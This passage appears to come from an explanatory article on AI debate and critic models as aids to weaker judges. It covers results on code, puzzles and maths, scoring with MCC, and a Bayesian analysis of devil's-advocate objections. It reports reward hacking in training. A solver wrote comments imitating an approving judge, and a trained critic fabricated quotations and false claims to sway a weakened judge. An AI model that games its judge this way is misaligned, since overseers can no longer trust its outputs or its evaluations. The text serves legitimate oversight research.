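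On the code problems, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer did not close the gap to debate, so the critic contributed more than extra text. A one-sided defense, much like a steelman, helped the judge recognize right answers but also made wrong ones more convincing. On the puzzles, reading the defense along with the answer reduced the share of all cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 rejected a right answer from 21.0% to 2.5%, but raised the share in which it accepted a wrong one from 16.0% to 27.7%.

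A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. For the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full exchange or only the critic's opening statement. Stopping after that statement cost at most half as much. So someone who wants one objection checked has little reason to pay for a long debate between models, at least when the critic hasn't been trained to win.

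### Training the critic as well

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had failed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model that answers the questions, rather than the judge, becomes more accurate. They used competition mathematics problems and a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model.

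1. The model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. In a longer version, the model returns to its first role and writes a rebuttal.
4. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the exchange and decides eight times whether the final answer is right.
5. The solver's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

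Training improves both roles but does not change the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the correlation between whether an answer is right and whether the judge accepts it. As before, $a$ is the share of answers that are right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. If $s$ is the share of all answers that it accepts, then

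$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{s(1-s)}}.$$

The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Like macro-F1, it scores yes-or-no verdicts and does not measure calibration. Kenton and colleagues could have used the eight votes to test calibration, for example by checking whether solutions that won six votes were right 75% of the time, but they don't report such a test.

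In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy lasting through training. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop. However, slower learning may explain part of why accuracy lasted. To keep training with two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would take longer to learn how to fool the judge.

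The solver's behavior is further evidence that the critic mattered. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver did not develop these tricks when it trained with a critic.

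The critic's default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that must confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behavior. The reward had made the critic a devil's advocate under both prompts. A prompt that told the solver to give convincing wrong answers also lost its effect, because solving the problems was an easier way to win.

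The trained critic pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. In one example, the solver correctly found two values of $x$, but the critic claimed that the method contradicted itself. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. The judge's instructions warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, which may have helped the judge reject invalid objections.

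The judge became easy to sway when the researchers weakened it by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which agrees with the experiments on code and puzzles. A rebuttal seems to be worth adding mainly when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't check the claims.

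Word limits addressed a different problem, the judge's bias toward length. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced with a penalty, stopped this, but the weakened judge still accepted invented quotations. The limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, even when the explanation would help the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training.

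The experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, supports that warning. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's group suspects the difference arose because the other team's model had already nearly mastered its easier problems, which led that team to restrict its reasoning. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

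Knowing that an answer is wrong is also different from convincing a judge that it is. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

### How much an objection should count

The critics in the code and puzzle experiments could agree with an answer, so an objection was evidence that the answer was wrong. A model told to "argue against your answer" always objects, so the reader can learn only from the quality of the objection, and only if objections to wrong answers look better than objections to right ones.

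Suppose a judge is 70% confident that an answer is right. A devil's advocate then writes an objection of a kind that looks convincing for 80% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should become

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.64.$$

If objections look convincing for 60% of right answers, a convincing objection should lower the judge's confidence by only six percentage points. If they look convincing for 40%, its confidence should fall to 54%. The judge should change its verdict only if that share is below about 34%.

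Over many such questions, a judge who overreacts by rejecting an answer whenever the objection looks convincing is right only 52% of the time. Without the critic, the judge could accept every answer and be right 70% of the time. Even a judge who uses the objections perfectly improves the Brier score only from 0.210 to 0.202.

The next table compares this devil's advocate with two critics from the experiments, again for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. For the devil's advocate, only objections that look convincing count.

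| Critic | Objection if the answer is wrong | Objection if the answer is right | Confidence after an objection | Confidence otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to agree | 78% | 1% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, free to agree | 63% | 16% | 38% | 84% |
| Devil's advocate | 80% | 60% | 64% | 82% |

The 4% figure is rough because Gemini objected to only one right answer in the experiment. Still, even the weaker critic's objection is much more informative than the devil's advocate's, because the critic is free to agree.

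The calculation assumes that the judge hasn't already counted the same evidence. gpt-oss-120b objected to wrong programs about ten times as often as to right ones, but its judge gained nothing because the judge could already find many of the errors itself. The same problem is likely when a user has a model argue against its own answer. In all of these debate experiments, the critic and judge came from the same developer, and *When does debate help a weak judge* suggests that related models may miss the same errors. A human judge might miss different ones, but the experiments with people in the previous section did not train debaters against human judges.

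Rewarding the critic for winning can make its objections less informative, because this also rewards convincing objections to right answers. In the example, if the share of right answers that draw a convincing objection rose from 60% to 80%, a convincing objection would no longer help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Self-Disagreement training avoids this incentive by giving no reward for writing the counterargument, but it needs questions with known answers.

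*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that critics offer checks that could prove an answer wrong, such as a counterexample, and state which premise would change the verdict. It also recommends comparing the critic with the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on the critic. This advice comes from code and puzzles, where a single failed test proves an answer wrong. Objections to a forecast are rarely that decisive. A judge can verify that two committee members called for a rate cut, but still has to decide how much that raises the chance of one.

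For the interest-rate question, a user could replace "argue against your answer" with "look for a fact that would change your answer, tell me how to check it, and say so if you find none." If the model reports when it finds nothing, the user learns something whether or not it raises an objection.
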